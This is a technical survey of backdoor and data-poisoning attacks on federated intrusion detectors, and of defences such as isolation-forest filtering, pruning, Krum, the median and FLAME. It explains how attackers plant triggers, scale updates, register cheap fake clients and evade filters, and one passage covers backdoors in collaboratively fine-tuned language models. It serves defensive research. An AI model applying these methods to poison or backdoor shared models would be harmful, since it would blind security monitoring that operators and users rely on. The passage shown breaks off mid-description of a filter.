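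Merzouk reports attack success rates above 99% in every federation once at least 30% of clients are malicious. That threshold is based on fewer tests than this suggests, because with the numbers of attackers tried, only the ten-client federation could have had exactly 30%. With 500 clients, the next share tested above 20% was 40%. All of these rates include any triggered intrusions that a clean detector would have accepted anyway.

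Poisoning by 40% of clients lowered the detector's ordinary accuracy by 3.84 percentage points in the federation of ten and by 6.15 points in the federation of 500. One likely reason is that the malicious clients seem to have labelled all their flows as benign, which left fewer clients to train the model to recognise intrusions.

The smaller loss would be hard to notice, because the accuracy of unpoisoned ten-client models had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With 500 clients the standard deviation was only 0.26 points, so a loss of 6.15 points would stand out to anyone who knew the detector's usual accuracy. But an attacker has little reason to go that far, since the attack already succeeded almost completely with 20% of clients.

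### Diluting the poison

If clients hold equal amounts of data, a simple product gives the share of the whole federation's training data that is poisoned:

federation-wide poison ≈ compromised share × poisoned fraction of each compromised client's data

If 10% of clients are compromised and each poisons 20% of its data, about 2% of the federation's data is poisoned. Multiplying the two percentages gives a slightly low estimate when the poison is added to a client's normal data, because the extra packets make the compromised clients' datasets larger. In the DÏoT example with 25 affected gateways, multiplying gives 4.2% of all packets, while the true figure is 4.8%.

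A bigger problem is that the success rate doesn't rise in proportion to the product. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) reports tests on language models that many clients fine-tune together. With 10% of each affected client's data poisoned, raising the share of affected clients from 10% to 40% only quadrupled the poisoned share of all data, from 1% to 4%, but raised the backdoor's success rate from less than 1% to more than 60%.

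Another test in that paper had a success rate above 70% with 2% of each affected client's data poisoned. Even if every client was affected, at most 2% of the federation's data was poisoned, half as much as for the 60% result. Other settings may have differed between the two tests, but the product alone doesn't predict the outcome.

The number of malicious clients can also be a misleading measure of an attack's strength. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) planted a backdoor in a classifier of simple sketches that ten clients trained together. The attack's success rate was 21.9% with three malicious clients, 31.3% with five and only 54.7% when all ten were malicious. They found that the amount of poisoned data reaching the aggregator explained these results better than the nominal share of malicious clients. Merzouk's experiment couldn't separate these two factors, because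 every client held the same number of flows.

The contrast with Merzouk's 99% is still large. Perifanis and Pavlidis started from a model that was already accurate and let clients adjust only its last layer, which holds 1.32% of the parameters. With so few adjustable parameters, the model may be unable to learn the trigger well, no matter which clients train it. A share of malicious clients that is large enough to backdoor one detector may therefore fail against another.

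The aggregation rule also matters, since one attacker among three barely affected the forest that Muallem and colleagues tested. The number of honest clients that hold examples of the chosen intrusion matters too.

The number of attackers needed also depends on how long training lasts. In the simplified trigger model, where no honest client contradicts the trigger, one attacker among ten needed about 50 rounds to get triggered scans past the detector. The attacker's effect in each round is proportional to its share of the weight, so a 1% share would need about 500 rounds and a 0.1% share about 5,000. A small share only delays this idealised backdoor. Merzouk's runs all ended after 100 rounds, and the attackers with a 10% share might have done better with more training.

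Some attacks can succeed with a very low share of compromised clients because their triggers work without poisoning. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) reports a high attack success rate with only 1% of clients compromised. The aggregator seldom selected those clients, and the paper concludes that the trigger can work even if nobody has planted it in the model. In that case the attacker has found an input that fools a clean model, and the number of colluding clients matters little.

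### When only some clients take part

Merzouk's figures describe clients that keep contributing throughout training. Large federations usually draw a few clients at random for each round. Suppose 5 of 100 clients are compromised and the aggregator draws 10. The chance that it draws none of the five is

(95/100) × (94/99) × … × (86/91) ≈ 0.58

At least one compromised client therefore takes part in about 42% of rounds, and two or more take part in about 8%. When exactly one takes part, it has 10% of that round's weight, twice the attacker's share of the federation. The chance that no compromised client takes part in any of ten rounds is below 0.5%.

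Sampling makes the poisoned updates arrive in bursts, but the compromised clients still get 5% of the weight on average over many rounds. The gaps between bursts could help the defender if honest training wears the backdoor away. They matter much less if the attacker scales up the update, since being sampled once may be enough to implant the backdoor.

In a very large federation, an attacker's clients may go many rounds without being selected. If the aggregator draws 50 of 34,000 clients per round, an attacker who controls 0.01% of all clients has three or four, and the aggregator would draw one of them about once every 200 rounds.

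### Ten companies or a million gateways

In a federation of ten equally weighted companies, one compromised member is 10% of the clients and two are 20%. Taken at face value, Merzouk's results would put the attack success rate above 60% with one compromised member and above 95% with two. A compromised share of 1% is impossible in such a federation, because the smallest nonzero share is 10%.

Reaching 10% of a million home gateways means getting into 100,000 homes. The attacker doesn't have to break into them one at a time, because the same malware spreads to every device with the same weakness. In their conference slides, Nguyen and colleagues cite a Mirai attack that used more than 145,000 infected devices. If each of those devices sat behind a different gateway in one federation of a million, the compromised share would be 14.5%.

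A botnet's devices are spread over many manufacturers, countries and networks, so most of them would be outside any one federation. But in a system like DÏoT, the attacker needs to compromise only a share of the homes with one type of device, and those devices may all have the same flaw.

The total number of clients is therefore a poor guide to safety. The number of clients that share a weakness one attacker could exploit is more useful.

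### Fake clients

An attacker may not need to compromise anyone. If a federation lets new clients join freely, the attacker can simply register some. To reach a share s of a federation with N honest clients, the number of fakes they need is

F = s × N / (1 − s)

With 1,000 honest clients, 112 fake clients make up just over 10% of the total and 250 make up 20%. If there are only ten honest clients, three fake ones make up 23%.

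Fake clients can require very little hardware. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes how an attacker could imitate many smartphones on one laptop with Android emulators, which are programs that behave like phones. Each fake client receives the current global model, as a real one does, but has no genuine training data.

*MPAF* (2022), the first attack designed around fake clients, doesn't require compromising any genuine ones. Each fake client subtracts the current global model from a randomly initialised one, scales up the difference and sends it as an update, which pulls the global model towards the untrained one. With 10% fake clients, this reduced accuracy by 32% on a shopping dataset, even though the aggregator discarded extreme values before averaging.

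*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the cost of fake and compromised clients. It assumes that an attacker can rent control of an infected IoT device for $1 and that only 1% of infected devices run the software the federation uses. A usable compromised client then costs $100, because the attacker has to rent 100 devices to find one, while a fake client costs $1.

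They also tested a hybrid attacker, who trains a generative model on data from a few compromised clients and gives the synthetic data to the fake clients. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 original clients and a malicious share of 20%. The aggregator took the median of each parameter instead of the average.

| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
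| 251 fake | $251 | 32.78% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.29% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.61% |

With ten classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time. Using a single client's data, the fake clients had nearly the same effect as 200 compromised clients, at about an eightieth of the price. The prices are assumptions, but compromising clients would cost far more under any plausible prices.

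All three papers study untargeted attacks, so they don't show that fake clients can plant a backdoor in an intrusion detector, though fake clients probably could. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that good public data can replace the data from compromised clients. An attacker could add a trigger to that data, run the normal training program on it, and send updates of ordinary size.

Whether an attacker can add fake clients depends on how clients join the federation. Ten companies under contract with one another know who the members are. A gateway manufacturer can require each client to prove that it runs on a genuine device, although an attacker can still buy genuine devices. A federation built on free software that anyone can install has much less protection.

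### Two opposing results

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that poisoning research assumes far too many attackers. Studies often assume that 25% of clients are compromised. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones. For large federations, the paper puts the realistic upper limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers who can only poison data, and 0.01% for attackers who control the client's software.

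Shejwalkar and colleagues defend these limits mostly on cost. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, rent a large botnet or build one, then hide it from security software and keep adapting to changes in the training program. People with that much access could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator keeps fake clients out, and say that an operator who can't should fix that before deploying federated learning.

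They tested these shares on images and shopping records, with 1,000 to 34,000 clients and 25 or 50 drawn per round. When up to 1% of clients were compromised, both clipping updates to a fixed length and more elaborate rules kept the loss of accuracy below about one percentage point in most settings. They also found that limiting how much data each client can contribute defended effectively against data poisoning.

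The results for plain averaging are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that it is "highly robust". With 0.01% of clients sending manipulated updates, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.4% on the shopping records. For handwritten characters, the reported drop is from 83.4% to 73.4% in the introduction but only about two points in the results section.

The measure of damage also favours the defender. It compares the highest accuracy the model reaches at any point in training, with and without the attack. Against plain averaging, the attacker sends an update so large that taking part in one round is enough to ruin the model. If that happens in round 300, the accuracy from round 299 still counts. An operator who tests every version and keeps the best one would benefit in the same way, but one who automatically installs the latest version wouldn't.

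Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*. They report that with 0.5% of clients compromised, their attack, CollaPois, had a backdoor success rate above 70% at 15% of the honest clients, despite robust aggregation.

Their attacker pools the compromised clients' data and trains a complete backdoored model, X. Whenever the aggregator selects a compromised client, that client sends nearly the whole difference between X and the current global model G:

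update = ψ × (X − G), where ψ is a random number between 0.9 and 1

This is model replacement without the large scaling factor. It relies on many rounds and on honest clients having very different data, so that their updates point in many directions and partly cancel, while every malicious update points towards X. If the honest updates cancelled completely, attackers with 0.5% of the weight would close about 0.475% of the remaining gap in an average round and halve the gap in just under 150 rounds.

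Lai and colleagues derive a minimum share of attackers from the same idea. They assume that honest updates pull against the attack at angles with mean μ and standard deviation σ, in radians, and that all updates have the same maximum length. With ψ between 0.9 and 1, the condition for the global model to move closer to X in a round is

compromised share ≥ (2 − σ² − μ²) / (3.9 − σ² − μ²)

If every honest update points directly away from X, μ and σ are both 0 and the attacker needs about 51% of clients. This minimum falls as the honest updates turn away from that direction, and under the formula it reaches zero when they are all about 81 degrees from it. But the derivation replaces the cosine of each angle with an approximation that is accurate only for small angles. With the exact cosine, the attacker would still need about 14% of clients at 81 degrees, and the minimum would reach zero only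 at 90 degrees, where honest updates no longer oppose the attack. Lai and colleagues are right that scattered updates help the attacker, but their formula is unreliable for the small shares of clients they emphasise.

The headline result also needs careful interpretation because it describes the most affected clients, whom Lai and colleagues ranked by the sum of ordinary accuracy and attack success rate. Their success rate counts every triggered example that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, including examples that already belonged to it. A client whose data nearly all came from that class would therefore score highly on both measures even with a clean model. Such clients are more common when data are split very unevenly among clients.

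This can't explain the average success rate of 91.25% on handwritten characters with 1% of clients compromised, because that task has 62 classes and few examples would belong to the chosen class by chance. Clipping didn't help much, since success rates still reached 91.60% when it was in use.

The two studies differ in several of their assumptions:

| | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
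| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker's goal | Lower accuracy in general | Plant a backdoor |
| Share considered realistic with full control of clients | Up to 0.01% | 0.01% to 10% |
| Main shares tested | 0.01% to 10% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Clients | 1,000 to 34,000 | 3,400 and 5,600 |
| Measure | Best average accuracy during training | Backdoor success, often at the most affected clients |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to counteract the updates from all the honest clients, while a backdoor needs to change only how the model treats inputs those clients rarely see. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix, noting that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. Their evidence that simple defences suffice therefore doesn't cover an attacker who wants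 a detector to miss one kind of intrusion.

Researchers also disagree about what share of clients an attacker can fully control. Lai and colleagues cite Shejwalkar and colleagues to support a range of 0.01% to 10%, but Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.01% practical for this kind of attacker. The 0.5% in the headline result is 50 times that limit.

That limit may be too strict for home networks. It is based on phones, which have security updates and checks for tampering, while many cameras and routers have neither. A botnet the size of Mirai could plausibly include 5,000 gateways, or 0.5% of a federation of a million, if the attacker can control the gateways themselves and not just the devices behind them.

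Shejwalkar and colleagues argue separately that model poisoning is impractical in small federations of organisations, because members have contracts, professional IT staff and a lot to lose. In their tests of data poisoning, malicious customers, a small minority of everyone who supplied data, fed bad data to 50 organisations. This had no effect even with plain averaging. The tests don't cover a member organisation that deliberately poisons its own data. In a federation of ten, that member would have a tenth of the weight in every round.

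## What signs do these attacks leave in traffic, accuracy and the finished model?

Only the client sees its training traffic, so only the client can remove poisoned data before it affects an update. After training, an operator can test the detector's accuracy or examine the model itself. None of these checks requires comparing clients' updates.

### Filtering traffic before training

Anley, Genovese and colleagues (2025), in *FLIFRA*, combined a filter at each client with a reputation system at the aggregator. The filter is an isolation forest, which repeatedly picks a random feature and a random value and splits the records there. An unusual record ends up alone after a few splits, while a record with many similar neighbours takes longer. The forest averages over many such trees and gives each record a score:

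score = 2^(−average number of splits / typical number of splits)

A record scores 0.5 if it takes the typical number of splits and about 0.84 if it takes a quarter of that number. The client discards the highest-scoring records and trains on the rest.

A setting called the contamination level determines what share of its records the gateway discards. At 5%, a gateway with 3,000 clean packets discards 150 of them for no benefit. If an infected device has added 600 malicious packets, the gateway discards 180 of the 3,600. Even if all 180 are malicious, 420 malicious packets remain, equal to 14% of the number of clean packets, which is within the range that worked against DÏoT.

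Anley and colleagues also describe updating the threshold over a rolling window. This might catch a sudden burst of poisoning, but an attacker who increased it gradually, as in the Boiling Frog attack, could cause the threshold to rise too.

With the filter's contamination level set to 5%, the reported detection rate is more than 95% of poisoning, with under 3% false alarms. At a setting of 1%, it is about 85%, with under 1% false alarms. If these rates refer to individual records, the tests must have contained very little poison, because a filter that discards 1% of records can remove 85% of the poison only if poison makes up less than about 1.2% of the data.

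The main experiments had at least 100 clients per round, with 10% to 40% of them poisoned. The table gives F1 scores with 40% of clients poisoned. The difference between the last two columns shows what the local filter adds.

| Dataset | FedAvg | Reputation only | Filter and reputation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIC-IDS2018 | 85.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| BoT-IoT | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 84.9% | 89.9% | 92.9% |

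The filter added 2.6 to 3.5 points here, and 1.0 to 1.3 points when 10% of clients were poisoned. By Anley and colleagues' BoT-IoT figures, training took about 88 minutes in total, compared with 60 for FedAvg, even though they say faster convergence offsets the slower rounds.

They assume an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor as well as reduce accuracy, but they report no attack success rate, and a higher F1 score doesn't show that the filter removed a backdoor. Their attacker also fully controls the compromised clients, so it could switch the filter off. The filter makes more sense for an honest gateway with an infected device behind it, or for a site that mislabels traffic by accident.

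### Unusual traffic and poisoned traffic

Any such filter can discard new but legitimate traffic. When a firmware update makes a camera contact a new server, the first packets to that server are rare, so an isolation forest is likely to discard them. The detector then doesn't learn that this traffic is normal and may raise the false alarms that retraining was supposed to prevent.

The filter could even help an attacker who flips labels. If an honest site has 200 port scans among 10,000 flows, a filter that removes 5% of flows might remove all 200, along with the correct labels that would have counteracted the attacker's false ones. A filter that uses only features also can't distinguish a scan labelled "benign" from one labelled correctly.

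Poison doesn't have to look unusual. Anley and colleagues acknowledge that client-side filters struggle with coordinated attacks that imitate benign behaviour. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) tested a trigger that makes the same set of changes to every poisoned row but keeps each value within its normal range, using general tables of data rather than network traffic. An isolation forest flagged as many rows as had been poisoned, 520 in one table and 9,296 in another, but every row it flagged was clean. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 10 and 186 poisoned rows respectively, so the poisoned rows evidently looked more ordinary than most clean ones.

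A filter can do better if it uses what defenders know about the attack. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested such a filter against the trigger made of botnet connections.

1. Keep only the most influential features, since strong triggers tend to use them. For network traffic, this meant four out of about 1,100.
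2. Group the benign-labelled records into clusters of similar records.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the records labelled malicious.
4. Add the clusters that this model predicts best, retrain, and repeat until the training set includes 80% of the clusters.
5. Discard the other clusters.

The filter reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 6.45%, with false alarms on 0.02% to 0.21% of benign test records. It missed more of the poisoned data when the attacker generated connections to resemble benign traffic, although that attack was weaker to begin with. Replacing the influential features in suspicious clusters, instead of discarding the clusters, preserved more of the detector's accuracy, but the attack success rate reached 11%.

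These results come from centralised training. A home gateway has far less traffic to cluster, and the 20% of clusters it discards would probably include much of its new, legitimate behaviour. The method also assumes that the attacker can't change labels, so it doesn't cover a malicious site that controls its own data.

### Why accuracy hides a backdoor

Suppose an operator tests a detector on 10,000 flows, of which 100 are port scans. The clean detector correctly classifies 99% of the scans and 99% of the other traffic. One poisoned version misses every scan, and another misses only scans that contain a trigger absent from the test set.

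| Detector | Overall accuracy | Recall on ordinary scans | Triggered scans accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 99.0% | 99% | 1% |
| Misses all scans | 98.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Has a trigger backdoor | 99.0% | 99% | 100% |

Missing the whole class lowers the detector's accuracy by about one point, and the backdoor doesn't lower it at all. A larger test set wouldn't help detect the backdoor unless some of its intrusions contained the trigger.

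Even adding the trigger to every test flow may barely change overall accuracy. In the experiments by Høyheim and colleagues, overall accuracy fell only from 99.29% to 97.79%, because malicious flows made up only about 3% of the dataset. Accuracy on malicious flows fell from 91.34% to 5.19%.

Accuracy can also recover while a backdoor remains, so an operator who judges a defence by accuracy alone could wrongly think it had worked. In one of Tusar and Sazid's tests on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, plain averaging gave 73.9% accuracy and a 95.0% attack success rate. With their defence, accuracy rose to 92.4%, but the attack success rate was 96.7%.

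Cruder poisoning is easier to notice. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) found that label flipping reduced the accuracy of centrally trained detectors by up to 40%. They rate an attack that makes malicious records resemble benign ones as much harder to detect, but it also sharply reduced accuracy on one of their three datasets, at least for logistic regression and neural networks.

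### Testing each intrusion separately

Measuring recall for each intrusion class would expose a detector that misses all scans, but it would also reveal weaknesses unrelated to poisoning. On clean CICIoT2023 data, Wulnye and colleagues' random forest had 99.29% accuracy but an F1 score of 74.24%, probably because it did badly on some of the rarer intrusions.

The operator needs enough labelled examples of each class to measure its recall reliably. One of Tusar and Sazid's datasets contains only five examples of network worms, so one miss lowers recall by 20 percentage points. The operator also needs earlier results for comparison, because the detector may always have been poor at recognising a particular intrusion.

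Another check is to replay recordings of known intrusions through the complete detector after each round of training. This suits an anomaly detector such as DÏoT, which has no intrusion classes. If DÏoT had learned to accept ordinary Mirai traffic, replaying that traffic should reveal it. The gateway must keep the recordings out of its training data, or the detector could learn to accept them.

Bachl and colleagues point out that GENESIDS, a tool that generates hostile traffic for testing detectors, might uncover a backdoor if it produced an intrusion that the detector unexpectedly missed. A tester can improve the odds by varying packet lengths, timing and header fields, but the number of tests grows quickly. Trying 20 values for each of 80 features, one feature at a time, takes 1,600 tests per intrusion, and trying every pair of features takes about 1.26 million.

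Defences work much better when the defender knows the trigger. When Tusar and Sazid let their defence test each client's model with the attacker's exact trigger, the attack success rate fell from 49% to 12%. They argue that many earlier defences looked effective because their tests supplied the trigger, which a real operator wouldn't have.

### Looking for the trigger inside the model

An operator who doesn't know the trigger can look for it with partial dependence plots, which show how the model's average prediction changes with each feature. To draw one, the operator sets a feature to the same value in every flow, records the average prediction, and repeats with other values. Bachl and colleagues' plot for variation in the TTL showed a sudden drop in predicted hostility at low values. This was suspicious because TTL variation should have little effect on the prediction.

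The average TTL also had a strong influence, but this came from an accidental difference between hostile and benign traffic in the dataset. A plot can therefore reveal a weakness without showing whether someone planted it. An attacker could exploit either a planted or an accidental weakness, so Bachl and colleagues recommend leaving unnecessary features out of the detector.

Spelter and colleagues tried to separate planted weaknesses from natural ones by comparing the suspect detector with one trained on a small set of trusted data. For each feature, they measured the change needed to make intrusions look benign and how often that change worked, then scored the difference between the two detectors. The poisoned feature ranked first in two of their three examples and second in the other, where it scored 0.889 against 0.914 for an unpoisoned feature. The method narrows the search considerably,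 but it tests features one at a time, so it may miss a trigger that needs several at once.

Høyheim and colleagues looked at how much each feature contributed to the model's "benign" predictions. Flows with the trigger formed a separate cluster in which the maximum TTL had an unusually large influence. They then removed the model's connections that carried this influence. Accuracy on triggered malicious flows rose from 5.19% to 90.91%, with almost no loss on clean traffic and no retraining.

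This method needs data that contains the trigger, and Høyheim and colleagues note that such data may be unavailable in a federation. An honest gateway might have none until someone uses the trigger against it. The method also can't distinguish a backdoor from overfitting, where a model relies too heavily on quirks of its training data, so an analyst has to make that judgement.

### Removing the backdoor by pruning and retraining

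Pruning assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate. The operator runs clean traffic through the model and disables the least active neurons. Fine-tuning continues training on clean data to try to remove the backdoor. Fine-pruning combines the two.

Bachl and colleagues tried pruning, fine-tuning and fine-pruning on a neural network with five layers of 512 neurons. Pruning didn't remove the backdoor at all, and disabling too many neurons reduced accuracy on normal traffic. Many neurons responded to both the trigger and ordinary traffic, so there was no separate group of backdoor neurons to disable. Fine-tuning took longer than training a new model from scratch and weakened the backdoor only slightly. Fine-pruning had a noticeable effect only when they pruned the first layer.

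Pruning worked much better on their random forest because each leaf of a decision tree handles a distinct set of flows. Removing a leaf that only the backdoor uses doesn't change how the tree classifies other flows. On UNSW-NB15, accuracy stayed above 99% after they removed 90% of the leaves.

Later tests of fine-pruning on neural networks had very different results. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested it on a table of forest measurements, where it cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 4.2% and lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 92.1%. Much of the disagreement between studies may come from how they used the trigger.

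| Study | Data | Use of the trigger during repair | Attack success afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bachl and colleagues | Network flows | None | Mostly unchanged |
| Tajalli and colleagues | Five general tables | None | 0.15% to 99.96% |
| Pleiter and colleagues | Forest measurements | To decide when to stop pruning | 4.2% |
| Spelter and colleagues | Network flows | To choose which neurons to prune | 1% to 3%, but 26% in one test |

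Pleiter and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender couldn't measure attack success and so wouldn't know when to stop. Spelter and colleagues' repair depends on first finding the trigger. Oddly, the exception in their results, at 26%, came from a model with 0.005% of its training data poisoned, while models with two and ten times as much poison fell to 1%.

The need for clean data is another obstacle. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues tested selective amnesia, which erases everything a model has learned by training it on random labels, then retrains it on the original task with clean data. With clean data equal to 5% of the training set, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 30%. With 1%, the method didn't stop the attack. Getting clean data requires expert analysts to check traffic for poison, and no single party in a federation can inspect all of it.

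### Why image methods struggle with feature tables

Many of these methods were first developed for images. One of them, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs a possible trigger for each class by finding the smallest change that makes the model assign other inputs to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, the method flags that class as the attacker's likely target.

Changing one important feature in a table may properly change a model's prediction, whereas changing a few pixels in an image shouldn't normally turn a car into a bird. Pleiter and colleagues found that high elevations made even a clean model predict a particular type of forest, so a search for triggers could mistake elevation for one. The false positives disappeared when they planted the trigger in a less important feature.

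The size of a change is also harder to define in network traffic than in images. Pixels share a scale, but a traffic table may contain durations, byte counts and protocols, and there is no small step from one protocol to another. Many intrusion detectors use decision trees, which have no neurons to prune.

Neural Cleanse can't flag a backdoor in a detector that only distinguishes benign from malicious traffic. It scores each class by its distance from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the typical distance. With two classes, both are equally far from the median, so the score is always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, which is below the alarm threshold of 2.

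This changes what some of Tajalli and colleagues' results mean. They present Neural Cleanse's failure as evidence that their trigger is stealthy, but four of their five datasets have two classes, and 11 of the 12 scores for backdoored models on those datasets lie between 0.66 and 0.68. On the fifth dataset, which has seven classes and gives a fairer test, backdoored models scored at most 1.52, while one clean model scored 1.91.

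### What a rule-based detector would still catch

A separate detector with fixed rules doesn't learn from the federation's traffic, so poisoned training can't change its decisions. For example, a rule might raise an alarm when a camera sends more than 500 packets a second to one address. The floods in DÏoT's tests, at about 1,400 packets a second, would set it off even if the learned detector had a backdoor. Changing a packet's TTL wouldn't help the attacker, because the rule counts packets. Signatures for known malware would also still work, as long as the trigger didn't alter the pattern they match.

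When a rule flags traffic that the learned detector accepts, the operator can investigate the recording of that traffic. If it contains a trigger, similar recordings could supply the examples that Høyheim and colleagues' method requires.

A rule-based detector would miss new intrusions that match no signature, scans slow enough to stay below its thresholds, and infected devices that are idle while they wait for commands. An attacker who knows the rules could design the backdoor to hide one of these.

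## Can the aggregator filter out or cancel poisoned updates?

Before changing the global model, the aggregator can compare the clients' updates and discard suspicious ones, or combine them using a rule that limits any one client's influence on the result. Both approaches have stopped backdoors in some tests on network traffic and failed completely in others.

### Comparing updates

An aggregator can compare two updates, u and v, by the distance between them or by their direction. If each has p parameters, the formulas are

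distance = √((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (uₚ − vₚ)²)

cosine = (u₁v₁ + … + uₚvₚ) / (length of u × length of v)

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Multiplying an update by 100 moves it far from the others but leaves its direction unchanged, so a cosine test alone can't detect scaling.

Krum uses distances. The operator assumes that at most f of the n clients are malicious, and the aggregator gives each update a score:

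score = sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours

Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so it discards less of the honest clients' training.

### Limiting each client's effect

Other rules treat each parameter separately. Suppose four honest clients want to change a parameter by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and an attacker sends 0.50. The plain average is 0.12. The median, or middle value, is 0.03. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, here one of each, and averages the rest, which also gives 0.03.

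If the attacker sends 0.04 instead, the median and the trimmed mean are still 0.03, a little above the honest clients' average of 0.025. Both rules stop extreme values, but an attacker who stays within the honest clients' range can still shift the result slightly.

Clipping limits the length of the whole update to a bound S:

clipped update = u × min(1, S / length of u)

After averaging, the aggregator can also add random noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter, as in the tests on DÏoT.

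### FLAME, step by step

In FLAME, which appeared as a preprint in 2021, Nguyen and colleagues combined filtering, clipping and noise. The aggregator does the following in each round:

1. It calculates the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, between every pair of client models.
2. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for one dense group that contains more than half of the models. The aggregator discards every model outside that group.
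3. The aggregator measures how far each model has moved from the previous global model and takes the median of these distances as S. It includes the discarded models, so that S reflects the honest majority.
4. It clips the remaining models to S.
5. It averages them with equal weights.
6. It adds noise with a standard deviation of λS, where λ is a fixed setting (0.01 for IoT traffic).

FLAME's first two steps target models that point in an unusual direction. Clipping targets scaled updates, and the noise targets backdoors close enough to honest updates to get past both the direction filter and clipping. Older filters, including the one in the DÏoT tests, always discarded the smaller of two groups, so they could throw out honest models when nobody was attacking. An attacker could also fool them by sending a few very different decoys. FLAME treats every model outside the main group as an outlier,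 even when the outliers differ from one another.

Nguyen and colleagues' formula for the filter compares complete models, whose direction changes when a client scales its update. They argue that scaling can't affect the filter because it doesn't change an update's direction, but this would hold only if the formula compared updates.

Recalculating the bound S in every round mattered. With a fixed bound of 0.5, the backdoor failed but main task accuracy fell to 0%. With a fixed bound of 10, the backdoor succeeded every time once the poisoned data rate reached 35%. Honest updates also get shorter as training converges, so a bound that suits the early rounds is too loose later.

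The main tests on IoT traffic used recordings from 78 devices of 24 types, with 13 Mirai behaviours as backdoors. The attackers added a training penalty for models that looked unusual.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Main task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 100% | 84.0% |
| Clipping and noise only | 14.8% | 82.3% |
| Median | 0% | 87.7% |
| FLAME | 0% | 99.8% |

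The median stopped the backdoor as completely as FLAME did, but its detector wrongly flagged 12.3% of benign inputs, compared with 0.2% for FLAME. Krum was worse than no defence because it lowered accuracy and left the backdoor intact.

The filtering results suggest why. Krum kept no honest models, and 24.2% of those it rejected were malicious. These figures fit a round with 25 attackers among 100 clients, in which Krum kept one poisoned model and rejected the other 24 along with all 75 honest ones. A penalty for looking unusual can make poisoned models closely resemble each other, and Krum selects for that resemblance.

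FLAME kept only honest models, but 59.5% of the models it rejected were malicious. With 25 attackers, that would mean it rejected all of them and also 17 of the 75 honest clients. This did little harm here because the researchers had divided each device type's recordings among the clients, so the remaining clients had much the same traffic as the honest ones that were rejected.

### How much the noise contributes

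Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much noise it takes to remove the backdoor when 40 of 100 clients are malicious. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the main task accuracy.

| Noise (σ) | Noise only | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

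Noise alone fully removed the backdoor only at a level that made the detector flag almost half of all benign inputs. With the filter and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough. But the table doesn't include results without noise, so the filter may have removed every poisoned model by itself.

Another test gives better evidence that the later steps, clipping and noise, matter. To make poisoned models harder to distinguish from honest ones, 80 of 200 clients poisoned their data at random rates between 5% and 20%. Only about a third of the models the filter accepted were honest, although honest clients made up 60% of the federation, so filtering increased the attackers' share. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with the filter alone, but never when clipping and noise were added.

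Nguyen and colleagues justify the noise with a proof based on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that changing one training record has little effect on the probability of any outcome. The argument is that if training gives nearly the same model with and without the poisoned records, the model can't contain a backdoor. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number, ε. Changing one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance.

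For IoT traffic, FLAME used ε = 395, which permits a factor of about 10¹⁷¹, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The proof also covers only linear models, while the IoT detector is a recurrent neural network. The evidence for FLAME therefore comes from its experiments, which support it only when fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

### A filter that every backdoor passed

*PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, October 2026) describes a defence for oil companies whose sites want to train a detector together. Its backdoor results are much less encouraging than FLAME's.

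They simulated ten sites with about 223,000 flows from Edge-IIoTset, a public collection of industrial IoT traffic with 14 types of intrusion. They deliberately divided the flows unevenly, so that intrusions made up 14% of the traffic at some sites and 95% at others. Two sites were malicious in the main tests. Training lasted 30 rounds, and they repeated each test with ten random seeds, which changed how the data was divided.

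The filter compares every update with a reference, r, that the aggregator gets by training on 1,500 flows it knows to be clean. It accepts an update u if

length of u ≤ 3.5 × length of r

cosine(u, r) ≥ −0.3

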